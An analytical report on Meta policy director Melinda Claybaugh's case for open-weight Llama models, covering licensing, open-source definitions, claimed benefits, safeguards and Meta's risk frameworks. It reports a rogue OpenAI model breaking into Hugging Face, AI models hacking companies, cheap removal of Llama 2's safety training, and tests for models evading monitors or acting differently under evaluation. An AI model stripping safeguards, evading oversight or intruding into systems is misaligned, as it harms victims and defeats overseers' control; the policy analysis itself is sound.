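# Melinda Claybaugh's public case for Meta's open AI models and her views on AI regulation

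## Claybaugh's role and what Meta means by open AI

Melinda Claybaugh is a director of privacy policy at Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2024 and 2025 she represented Meta in public discussions of artificial intelligence, mostly at United Nations meetings. She defended the company's practice of letting outsiders download its Llama language models, and she argued about how governments should regulate AI. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of the best-known ones run only on computers that their developers control, and users reach them through a website or an app. Since 2023 Meta has instead released the trained core of Llama as files that other people can run and change themselves. Meta calls this open source AI, but many people who work on open source software disagree with that label.

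### Her career and the record of her views

Claybaugh came to AI from privacy regulation. According to the International Institute of Communications' biography *Melinda Claybaugh*, she spent twelve years at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. She worked on privacy and data security enforcement cases, then moved to its international office and represented the United States in privacy talks at two intergovernmental economic groups, the OECD and APEC. At Meta, her team campaigns for privacy laws that are consistent across countries. In June 2025 a moderator introduced her as "director of privacy and AI policy", so her title seems to have expanded by then. The biography describes work in advocacy and policy design, not engineering, so when she says "we" about Llama, she is giving Meta's position and probably not describing her own choices.

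Claybaugh spoke about open models at greatest length in Geneva on 29 May 2024, at an event run by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The other panellists came from Google, the Linux Foundation, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Digital Watch published a machine transcript, *To share or not to share* (2024), and the ITU's *AI Governance Day* gives a brief official account. At one point the software merged two speakers, so the transcript wrongly attributes to Claybaugh an argument by Isabella Hampton of the Future of Life Institute about what to do when a model is too risky to open.

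Her next major appearance was in Canberra on 11 September 2024, before an Australian Senate inquiry into AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, part of the inquiry's report, refers readers to the official Hansard transcripts of the hearings. Press coverage, such as Lazzaro's (2024) *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to*, focused mostly on her answers about Meta's use of public posts as training material.

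In June 2025 she spoke at three sessions of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, in Norway. On 25 June she joined a session on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange. The live captions, in the Internet Governance Forum's *The Future of DPI Unpacking the Open Source AI Model* (2025), give only her first name. She also spoke that day at a main session on AI governance, which has a machine transcript in Digital Watch's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2025). The next day she was on a panel about international AI frameworks, captioned in the Internet Governance Forum's *High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025), but did not discuss open models there.

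### What there is to open

A language model has three main components: code, weights and training data. The code turns text into numbers and specifies a long series of multiplications and additions to perform on them. The weights are the numbers that the code multiplies by. The result is a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To train the model, developers start with random weights and feed in a huge amount of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. Llama 3, Meta's newest model when Claybaugh spoke in Geneva, came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

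Without the trained weights, the code for running a model produces gibberish, so it is of little use on its own. The training code is more informative because it shows how the developer built the model, and a well-funded competitor could use it to build another.

Most people want the weights, because whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines without paying the developer for each use or sending it any data. The developer also can't switch off a downloaded copy. Holders of the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, such as medical records or writing in a language that the original handles badly. Claybaugh was referring to fine-tuning when she said at the Internet Governance Forum that Meta lacks much of the data that would make its models useful to local communities, and that local developers can add it.

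A person who has the training data can check whose writing went into the model, which languages were barely represented, and whether the answers to a benchmark test were included. If they also had the training code and a great deal of computing power, they could try to rebuild the model from scratch. The weights don't contain a list of sources, so a person who has only the weights has to guess what was in the data.

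Chris Albon of the Wikimedia Foundation told the Geneva panel that the value of open source models is that "I can see everything about them". That is a fair description of Wikimedia's own models, but not of Llama. Wikimedia had more than 400 models in use, and it publishes the training code, the evaluations and even the internal documentation. Even full access has limits. At the Internet Governance Forum, an official from the Norwegian tax administration said from the audience that open weights or code can provide trust "on the formal level" but do little to explain a decision to the citizen it affects. Researchers can learn a lot by probing a model's weights, but the weights don't give a taxpayer a reason that they could dispute.

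### "Not a binary"

The moderator in Geneva asked Claybaugh how Meta decides what to open, and whether that covers algorithms, weights and training data. She replied that openness is "not a binary" and that "there's actually a real spectrum". She considered the argument over open versus closed a distraction from the details. Meta releases Llama's weights but not its training data, and she acknowledged that others draw the line elsewhere. She also counted testing and safeguards as part of a "responsible" open approach. She said that risks and business reasons affect each decision, and that Meta could not promise to open everything in future. The privacy professionals' association IAPP has since described a "cautious recalibration" by Meta, which is consistent with that reservation. At the main session in Norway, she again qualified Meta's commitment slightly, saying that it focuses "largely"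 on open source, according to the Digital Watch transcript.

Nobody on the Geneva panel disagreed with her about the spectrum of openness. Melike Yetken Krilla of Google listed several grades, including API access, where the developer keeps the model on its own computers and outside programs send it requests. Hampton thought it would be wrong to decide on the spot to open or close everything.

Describing openness as a single spectrum is accurate but incomplete, because a developer makes separate choices about which parts to release, who may have them and what those people may do with them. If one company shows its full training data to ten vetted researchers and another releases its weights worldwide under a licence that forbids commercial use, it isn't obvious which is more open. In Geneva, Claybaugh discussed parts and recipients but not licence terms, which are the weakest point in Llama's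 claim to be "open source".

Releasing a model's weights is a binary step on the spectrum, because the developer can't take them back once one recipient leaks them. Claybaugh suggested that a developer might release a model to researchers first and then "more fully after there's been some pressure testing". Meta had already tried something similar in February 2023, when it offered the weights of the first Llama only to approved researchers. Within two weeks, somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing a model through an API, without holding the weights. Claybaugh didn't specify which kind of access she meant.

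### Is Llama open source?

When Claybaugh spoke in Geneva, there was no settled definition of open source AI by which to judge Llama. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, said on the same panel that he could define open source software very clearly, but that for an open language model "no one can really give you a very good answer". He added that practitioners got upset when people used the term "open source" for one. His foundation was working on a framework that would grade the openness of each component separately.

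Five months later the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the definition of open source software since 1998, published a definition for open source AI. Under its Open Source AI Definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't always have to hand over the data itself. Whether Meta's models qualify therefore depends on the terms of the licence and how well Meta describes its training data, and Claybaugh's statement that Meta keeps that data does not settle it.

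| What the definition requires | How Llama does |
|---|---|
| Use for any purpose, without permission | Fails. Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's consent, and a use policy bans listed purposes for everyone |
| Freedom to study | Partial. Anyone with the files can inspect the weights, but not the data behind them |
| Freedom to modify | Mostly passes, within the limits of the use policy |
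| Freedom to share | Partial. People may pass the model on, but Meta's restrictions travel with it |
| Weights | Passes |
| Complete code | Partial. Meta publishes code for running the model, not everything it used in training |
| Detailed information about data | Fails. Meta gives a general description, too vague for anyone to rebuild the data set |

The 700 million clause counts a company's users in the month before Meta released the version in question, so a start-up that later becomes enormous keeps its rights to that version. Only a handful of companies are big enough for the clause to apply, and it doesn't affect a hospital or a small software firm. Meta can grant or refuse those few companies a licence as it likes, so some of its largest rivals can't use Llama without Meta's permission.

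Another restriction affects far more people. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under a use policy that denies individuals and companies in the European Union a licence for any model that handles images as well as text, which includes every Llama 4 model. (Europeans may still use products that other people build on it.) Two months later Claybaugh told the Internet Governance Forum that Meta makes its model "available for free to anyone to build on it". The model is free of charge, but the EU restriction means that not everyone may build on it.

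In response to the Open Source Initiative, Meta said that no single definition of open source AI exists, and that older definitions, written for software, do not capture the complexity of today's models. This is a reasonable point about training data, which has no equivalent in ordinary software. Open source advocates also disagree about what to require. Some attacked the new definition as too lenient because it lets developers keep any data private at all.

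But the reply does not justify the licence's cap on the number of users, which has no special connection to AI. A word processor with the same clause would fail the 1998 definition, which rules out discrimination against persons or groups. Meta could drop the clause before anyone resolves the hard questions about data.

Meta could have described Llama in other terms. Krilla told the Geneva panel that Google had released its Gemma model "at an open level, but not open source". Like Llama, Gemma came with downloadable weights and conditions on their use. "Open-weight" is now a common term for such models, and it describes Llama accurately.

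Critics call Meta's choice of words "open washing", a term modelled on greenwashing, for using the good reputation of open source to promote a product that hasn't earned it. The charge came up again when Meta sponsored a white paper on the benefits of open source AI by Zemlin's organisation, the Linux Foundation. In Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over open source AI claims*, Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, objects that Llama's licence restricts commercial use, whereas open source should allow unrestricted use. Her objection is correct as a reading of the definition, but it overstates the practical burden on most businesses because the user cap affects so few companies. Brock also credits Meta with contributing to the wider debate. The data company Databricks also faced accusations of open washing, over its DBRX model in 2024.

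Brock worries more about the law. Legislators increasingly refer to open source when they write rules for AI, and if they regulate it more lightly, the label becomes worth money. Claybaugh wants the law to distinguish between open and closed models, and in Geneva she complained of attempts to regulate all AI the same way, "regardless of whether it's open or closed". But a rule that treats open models differently has to define which models count as open, and describing openness as a spectrum doesn't settle that.

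Two audience members at the session on digital public infrastructure in Norway asked what the panel meant by open source AI. One, a researcher from a group working on technology and social justice, said that a few companies still control the underlying models. To her, the term implied democratic development as well as democratic access. Larry Wade of PayPal answered with an analogy to the open infrastructure of the internet but did not define the term. The other, Satish, who had worked with open source for more than twenty years, said he sensed some uncertainty in how the panel used the term and asked whether they meant code, weights or datasets.

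The moderator, Judith Vega of the World Economic Forum, replied that they meant something common, free and accessible that different people could build upon, and she thought Claybaugh had meant the same. Llama easily meets that definition, as does nearly any model with downloadable weights, because the definition leaves out the licence and the training data. The captions contain no reply from Claybaugh to either question, but she may have left by then. Her last recorded turn came before the audience spoke, and a little later another panellist, joining by video, said she was not sure whether "Melinda is still with us".

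## The argument that open models spread benefits and competition

Claybaugh's practical case for releasing Llama starts from the cost of making such a model. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few organisations can afford. In a March 2024 comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was studying open models, Meta cited estimates that training the next generation of models would cost more than $1 billion within a few years.

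When Meta publishes a model's weights, other developers don't have to pay to train a model from scratch. As Claybaugh put it in Geneva, "You can build on a model". Developers still have to pay for fine-tuning, but a start-up or a university can afford that. They can use local data, such as school curricula or text in less common languages, to make products for people whom a large company wouldn't bother to serve.

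Her two main examples in the Digital Watch transcript were a mathematics tutor that a Korean company had built on Llama and fitted to the national curriculum, and a project in India that gave women information about child care and their children's health. A year later, according to the Internet Governance Forum captions, she added the example of homework help in local languages and said people had downloaded Llama "millions and millions of times".

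The argument is right about training costs, but it should compare Llama with paid access to a closed model. Without Llama, a tutoring company would have paid for that access rather than trained a large language model from scratch. Meta acknowledged to the NTIA that developers can also fine-tune a model through an API, but it claimed that holding the weights is cheaper and more flexible, and gives developers more control over their data.

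The point about data is solid, and it matters to a hospital with patient records to protect. Whether the hospital saves money by running its own copy depends on how heavily it uses the model. At two bytes each, the 70 billion weights of the larger Llama 3 take up 140 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary office computer's graphics card can hold. The hospital has to buy or rent powerful hardware however few people use the model, while an API charges by use, so a closed model may well be cheaper for a small project. A letter supporting open weights that Microsoft (2026) published in August makes the better comparison, since it contrasts open weights with "paying frontier-model prices for every task" as well as with training a model from scratch.

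### Did the projects work?

Claybaugh didn't name the Korean company. It was probably Mathpresso, which runs a popular study app and built a mathematics model on Llama 2. In January 2024 Mathpresso reported that its model had outscored a similar Microsoft model on standard mathematics tests. That is a technical achievement, but being able to solve problems doesn't guarantee good teaching. To know whether the product helped, we would need to compare the marks of pupils who used it with those of similar pupils who didn't.

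Meta supports such projects through its Llama Impact Grants programme, which invites proposals, helps developers refine them and funds some of the finalists. Meta told the NTIA that over 800 applicants had applied, and described two of the projects. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center was building a system to answer medical questions about scans in several languages, and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in the US wanted to match cancer patients with clinical trials. Both projects sound worthwhile, but neither institution is the kind of under-resourced community that Claybaugh had in mind, and the number of applicants is evidence only of demand for free models and grant money.

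The best evidence that AI tutoring can help pupils in a poorer country involves a closed model. In 2024 World Bank researchers ran a randomised trial of an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in which secondary school pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, then based on OpenAI's GPT-4. After six weeks they scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils who hadn't taken part, which is a large effect for a school programme. Teachers guided the sessions and the control group got no extra lessons, so the chatbot can't be credited with the whole gain. The trial nonetheless supports Claybaugh's claim that language models can help people in poorer countries, but it undercuts the idea that the models need open weights to do so.

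Open weights should matter more where the internet connection is poor or closed models handle the local language badly. Judith Okonkwo, who develops virtual reality projects in Africa, gave an example at the session in Norway. Her group had designed a voice-driven game to teach people about autism, but building it only in English limited who could play it. She said the group could now use open source AI tools to add other languages, but she did not report any results.

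She also listed a shortage of skills, weak infrastructure and too little local data as obstacles. Free weights don't fix any of these. Meta seems to recognise at least the skills shortage, because it gives grant recipients technical assistance, and Okonkwo said it was running a Llama accelerator in Nigeria with a government ministry. The more of this help a project needs, the less of its success we can credit to the free download.

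### The Linux Foundation's savings figure

In May 2025, the Linux Foundation published a white paper, sponsored by Meta, that drew on earlier research and surveys of organisations. About two-thirds of those surveyed thought open source AI was cheaper to deploy than proprietary AI. Digital Watch reports a stronger claim from the paper, that companies using proprietary AI tools spend over three times more.

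I would not rely on that figure as evidence about Llama.

The white paper's ratio closely resembles an estimate in a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source software did not exist. (Zemlin's figure of $9 trillion in savings, given in Geneva, also matches the paper.) Hoffmann and his colleagues calculated the cost of rewriting widely used open source programs, then assumed that every firm using a program would have to rewrite it separately. If the ratio comes from their paper, it describes a world without Linux or open source web servers and is almost no help in comparing the prices of language models.

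Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more relevant comparison in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that developers could run Llama 3.1, then the newest version, for roughly half the cost of using closed models such as GPT-4o. This is Meta's own estimate and prices have changed since, but a saving of half is easier to believe than one of two-thirds or more.

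### Competition and Meta's motive

Claybaugh said little about competition at these events. Meta made that argument in its comment to the NTIA, where it wrote that open models set a "floor" for competition. If a free model does most of what a closed one does, the closed model's owner can charge only for the difference, because customers will otherwise switch. Start-ups can also compete on the products they build without paying whatever a dominant supplier demands.

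The floor only works if the free model stays fairly close to the best closed ones. A free model could also discourage new companies from making their own, since a small firm would have to sell its model while a much larger company gives one away.

Zuckerberg was frank in his essay about how Meta benefits from open models. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want another company to have the same power over Meta's AI. If outsiders adopted Llama as a standard, they would also improve it and make tools for it, as programmers did for Linux. Releasing the weights cost Meta little, he argued, because selling access to models wasn't its business. A free Llama took potential customers from companies that do sell access, such as OpenAI, but barely reduced Meta's own revenue, nearly all of which comes from advertising.

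The competition argument can still be right despite this self-interest. If anything, the self-interest made Meta's commitment more believable than a promise of charity would have been, but only while that interest lasted.

In Norway, a researcher objected that a few companies still control the underlying models, which is the weak point in this argument. Wade replied that the engineers who built the internet's infrastructure made no money from it, while the companies that built applications on top did, and that developers who can choose between several open infrastructures will pick the best one. But Meta alone decides whether there will be another open Llama, while no single company has that control over the internet's basic protocols.

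A better reply is that control over a published model doesn't bring control over its successor. The Korean tutoring company can keep using the copy it has, and it can move to another developer's model if Meta stops publishing. That protects it against Meta, provided that other developers keep releasing good models. But the company still has no say in how those developers train their models, so the researcher's wish for democratic development remains unmet.

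### What Meta released after 2024

When Claybaugh declined in Geneva to promise that Meta would "open source everything for the future", she was stating existing company policy. Two months earlier Meta had told the NTIA that, given the cost of training, it might not make business sense to release some models "at first, or even at all".

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models and announced a larger one, Behemoth, which it held back. Many developers were disappointed, and Meta turned out to have entered a specially tuned version in a popular chatbot ranking. The poor reception forced Meta to change its strategy, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026). On 30 July 2025, five weeks after Claybaugh praised the free model in Norway, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

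Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta declined to release the weights on safety grounds. In August 2026 Meta changed course again, releasing Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that can run on a personal computer, and promising to open Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described Muse Spark 1.2 as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

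| Date | Model | Can outsiders download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Yes, under Meta's own licence |
| Earlier in 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | No |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes, under a new Meta licence |

Meta kept its promise by releasing Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms is version 1.2. But three days earlier, Meta had announced its "most capable models" in *Muse Wonder* (2026) and offered them through an API. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta to work on its new AI effort, has said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance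 reasons.

Meta still releases strong models but keeps its best ones closed. This hardly matters for a mathematics tutor, because the previous best model is good enough, but it matters more for competition. Meta now offers other developers access to its top models through an API, which is close to the business Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta wasn't in, so it could now lose customers to any model it gives away.

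The licence terms also vary. Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no cap on users, so it has fewer restrictions than Llama did. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the larger model has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free, whereas Claybaugh had said "anyone" could.

Running Muse Spark Open also costs money. It uses only 42 billion of its weights for each word or word fragment, but the computer has to keep all 816 billion in memory. For home use, Meta suggests two top-end Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights and needs only one graphics card, is more realistic for the small developers in Claybaugh's examples.

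Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights because its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, it wanted to reassure investors, and openness gave it a political argument for public and government support. These reasons are plausible, but they could disappear as quickly as the earlier ones did. If Meta caught up with its rivals, it would have less to gain from being the open alternative.

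### Chinese developers take the lead

Meta is careful to call Muse Spark Open the most capable *US* open-weight model, because Chinese companies lead the field. According to the Reuters report in 观察者网, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash can compete with top American systems, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models closed. In Europe, France's Mistral has released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion weights.

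This supports Claybaugh's argument about cost and local needs. A developer in Lagos or Seoul can now choose between strong free models from several companies, and would still have that choice if Meta stopped releasing models. The same report describes a case where this choice mattered. A rogue OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Restrictions on using closed models for cybersecurity work hindered the defence, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

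Meta had warned the NTIA that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would fill the gap with models that might not reflect American values. Chinese companies moved ahead anyway, during a period when Meta itself chose to keep Muse Spark closed. This weakens the patriotic argument for open models. Zuckerberg partly blames American policy, saying that US labs face extra limits on training data. He also wants the government to reconsider its policy on distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. He may be right that these rules slow American developers down, but they don't explain why Meta withheld a model it had already trained.

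Zuckerberg opposes restricting access to foreign open models and wants American ones to win by being better. That is consistent with what Meta told the NTIA about competition, although Meta now faces competition from open models too. Developers will pay for Muse Wonder only if it is worth the extra cost over Kimi K3, which they can download.

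## The argument that open models can be released safely

Anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who want to defraud or attack someone. Claybaugh responded in Geneva that open source "does not mean no safeguards, no protections". According to the Digital Watch transcript, she said Meta filters training data, assesses and reduces risks during development, publishes a guide for developers, gives away protective software, and lets developers report faults. Meta made a stronger claim to the US government, that outside scrutiny generally makes open models safer than closed ones.

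### What the safeguards do after release

Meta told the NTIA that it filtered Llama 2's data before training, leaving out websites such as LinkedIn that hold a lot of personal information. A model can't repeat information it never learned, so every downloaded copy keeps this protection. In August 2025, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, tested how well filtering withstands retraining. They removed text about biological threats from the training data of some small models, then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models resisted far more of this retraining than models with ordinary safeguards did, but they could still use dangerous information that someone typed in.

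During development, Meta hires people to attack the model. Over 350 employees, contractors and outside staff tried to get Llama 2 to help with things like criminal planning and human trafficking. Developers use the results to train a model to refuse such requests. But this safety training only adjusts the weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Meta told the NTIA that a "sophisticated and resourced developer" might remove the guardrails, which understated how easy it is to remove them. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for binding safety rules, pointed to research that removed Llama 2's guardrails for only $200.

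The guide for developers explains how to look for risks in a product and deal with them. New America's *Responsible Use* (2023) reviewed the Llama 2 edition and found that Meta placed "a huge amount of trust" in developers and gave them rather vague advice. The review suggested working through specific uses. For example, a chatbot that only compares colleges can reject all other questions, so its developer has far fewer kinds of abuse to plan for. A better guide would help careful developers, but it can't restrain anyone who doesn't want to follow it.

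The protective software includes Llama Guard, a separate model that checks users' prompts and the main model's replies. Meta can improve Llama Guard after release and developers can install the new version, so it's the nearest thing Llama has to a security update. It only works if developers install it, and someone running Llama privately can leave it out.

Claybaugh called the reporting channels the most important safeguard. Meta had received dozens of bug reports and suggestions about Llama 2, and it used them to change the next generation of models. Those changes did not improve the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. The benefit also depends on Meta releasing another open model. People who find a weakness they want to exploit won't report it.

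Claybaugh's modest claim is true, but these safeguards mostly protect people who want protection. A school that builds a tutor on Llama gets a model that usually refuses harmful requests, along with a filter and some advice, but a criminal can discard nearly all of these.

### Scrutiny by outsiders

Meta based its bolder claim on a comparison with software security. It told the NTIA that developers of closed models have to rely on their own experts to find weaknesses, while a whole community can examine an open model. It added that secrecy creates "an illusion of security", because thieves or insiders could leak a closed model, and then only its developer would know enough to limit the damage.

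The comparison with Linux doesn't hold for repairs. If someone finds a hole in Linux, programmers can usually identify the faulty lines, publish a correction and get people to install it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. Meta conceded in the same comment that it can't patch a released model the way it patches software, and that determined, well-resourced people could defeat every method it knew of for regaining control of published weights. The developer of a closed model can change it on its own servers, and every user gets the fix.

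Meta's own examples support a narrower conclusion. Researchers found ways to trick BlenderBot 2, an early Meta chatbot, into remembering false information, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. The scrutiny improved the next model but didn't fix the one people already had. Meta also cited a 2023 study of attacks on safety training when it argued that closed models' protections can fail too. That is true, but the researchers developed those attacks on open models before finding that they also worked on closed ones. Open weights helped expose a weakness that many developers' models shared, but they also give attackers models to practise on.

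Some research requires access to a model's weights. Without them, nobody could have measured how cheaply Llama 2's safety training can be removed. Developers could limit access to vetted researchers, but the first Llama leaked when Meta did that.

### When Meta would withhold a model

In Geneva, Isabella Hampton of the Future of Life Institute called open source "a means to an end" and said it had worked well so far for transparency and competition. But she thought the methods for managing AI's risks were immature, and wanted developers to get better at measuring what a model can do before deciding whether to open it. For models that are too risky to open, she suggested looking for other ways to get the same benefits, such as the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers computing power and data.

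Meta also says it decides case by case whether to release a model. It told the NTIA that it had given only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, an audio model, partly because people might use it to impersonate voices. It had also held back a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Hampton and Meta therefore agree on the procedure, and the harder questions are what evidence should stop a release and who should judge that evidence.

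Meta gave its fullest answer in its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). Meta had signed a set of safety commitments in May 2024, around the time of an AI summit in Seoul that Claybaugh attended a week before the Geneva panel. The framework covers only catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Meta starts with outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. It then works out how someone could cause each outcome, which it calls a "threat scenario", and tests how much the model would help.

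The tests place a model at one of three risk levels. Meta revised these levels in April 2026 in the second version of its framework, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk. Stop development | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk. Continue only with proven safeguards |
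| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario, but not enough to carry it out. Do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario. Release only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | No significant help. Release | No substantial contribution. Release |

Replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" is less of a retreat in practice than it looks, because the 2025 version also instructed staff to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which Meta could release it. Meta says the new version strengthens its standards, which is true of the standard for what counts as dangerous.

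The Center for AI Policy criticised the 2025 version for covering only deliberate misuse, just as companies were starting to build AI agents that act on their own. Meta has since added "loss of control" as a third domain, with tests of whether a model can behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated, or evade the software that monitors it.

The Center also asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether Meta's model would escape the threshold if another model could do the same damage. Under the 2025 definition it apparently would, because a model was critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". In the 2026 version, a model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor". Meta also now compares the danger with what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so it can't excuse a dangerous model by saying that a rival's could do the same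 damage.

The Center objected that nothing forced Meta to keep its promises. That objection is weaker now, because a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But Meta still sets its own thresholds, and two of its executives decide which one a model has crossed.

### Testing the version that attackers would use

Thresholds are no use if Meta tests the wrong version of a model. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the Center for AI Policy complained that the company had apparently run its tests for catastrophic risk only on the version with safety training, which it called "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system".

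The objection is a good one, since anyone who wanted help with a weapon would remove the safety training before asking. Meta's technical paper described a trial in which teams planned imaginary chemical or biological attacks, some with the model and some without it. The model gave no significant advantage, but that answers the objection only if the teams had a version that wouldn't refuse them.

Meta has since accepted the point in its 2026 framework. Under it, staff assess a model's risk before adding safeguards. If Meta might release the weights, they also train the model further in the dangerous subject to find out the most an attacker could get from it. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple hacking exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, counts as high risk until it has gone through harder tests. Any safeguards have to withstand people who can retrain the model.

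Under these rules, a model could be safe for Meta to offer through an API but unsafe to release with open weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the first Muse Spark's risks acceptable for use in the company's own assistant, which is little evidence that releasing its weights would be safe. Meta (2026) reported in July that version 1.1 had reached the high risk level before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released it after several layers of protection had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. But some protections the framework mentions, such as rate limits, identity checks and monitoring for abuse, work only on servers that Meta or another provider controls.

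Three months later Meta published the weights of version 1.2, which is probably at least as capable. To satisfy its own framework, Meta needed to show either that 1.2 stays below the high level even after hostile retraining, or that the protections inside the weights survive it. The second would be difficult to show with current methods.

The framework's example of an adequate safeguard isn't very demanding either. On one set of questions about biological weapons, Meta wants safe responses at least 80% of the time, but only 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around refusals.

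### Marginal risk

Meta told the NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what closed models or older technology already pose. Its example was phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. Criminals did this long before language models existed, and the harm occurs only when somebody falls for the email. Language models can also help detect phishing.

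Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, made a similar argument in 2023. Two US senators had written to Zuckerberg about the leak of the first Llama, worried about fraud, spam and malware. Manning told VentureBeat that the model was less capable than the best closed ones. A research institute in the United Arab Emirates had also published a better open model by then, so withholding Llama would have made little difference.

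This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but if every developer uses it, each new open model raises the baseline for the next, and the danger could grow a great deal in steps that all look small. The 2026 framework avoids this problem because Meta now leaves AI out of the baseline.

The NTIA also assessed marginal risk. In July 2024 it recommended monitoring open models without restricting those already available, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2024). It left open the option of restricting some kinds of weights later, but warned that evidence of danger might emerge only after models with the dangerous abilities had been released. The NTIA was judging the models of mid-2024, and much has changed since.

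Open models have since moved closer to closed ones. NTIA quoted an estimate from the Center for AI Policy that they were about a year and a half behind. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI, using a different measure, put the average lag at about three months. The best Chinese open models can now compete with top American systems. A short lag makes any one release matter less, because similar models are available anyway. It also gives defenders less time to prepare before everyone has the same abilities without a developer's controls.

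Attackers have used open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber defence agency described malware that used an open model from Alibaba to write commands for infected computers. The agency linked the malware with moderate confidence to Russian military hackers. The commands were routine, and a competent hacker could have written them in advance, so the model seems to have added little.

A month later OpenAI published two open-weight models. It had first tested the larger one by retraining it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of existing open models. The Center for AI Policy had wanted this kind of test from Meta, and in this case the results supported release.

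Closed models cause harm as well. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used its closed Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, responded to Zuckerberg's August essay by saying that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. But Anthropic could see what the hackers using Claude were doing and ban their accounts, and nobody can do that with a private copy of an open model. Because misuse of private copies is harder to detect, known cases probably understate the misuse of open models.

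### Who is responsible for a released model?

In Norway, Claybaugh acknowledged this loss of visibility. She explained that after Meta tests and releases a model, other people add their own data and build their own applications. "We don't know how people are going to use it," she said, and "We can't see that", according to the transcript, Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025). She concluded that open models may need different rules from closed ones, depending on "who's responsible for what" along the AI value chain, which runs from the model's developer, through the businesses that adapt the model, to its users.

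She had said in Geneva that the principle is to look at what each party can control. If a hospital builds a diagnostic tool on Llama, the hospital rather than Meta decides which patients the tool is for and whether a doctor checks the results. But the hospital can't change what Meta put into the training data.

Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation put nearly all the responsibility downstream. He told the Geneva panel that air traffic control runs on open source software, but that the regulatory burden falls on the airline industry, not the programmers. Claybaugh replied "I agree" but said she wouldn't put the duties "only on the downstream folks", which leaves some duties with Meta.

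Her position is the better one. Zemlin's analogy works for a hospital, which regulators can find and inspect as they do an airline, but not for a fraudster with a downloaded model, who won't apply for a licence. If the only duties are downstream, the people most likely to cause serious harm are the least likely to carry them out.

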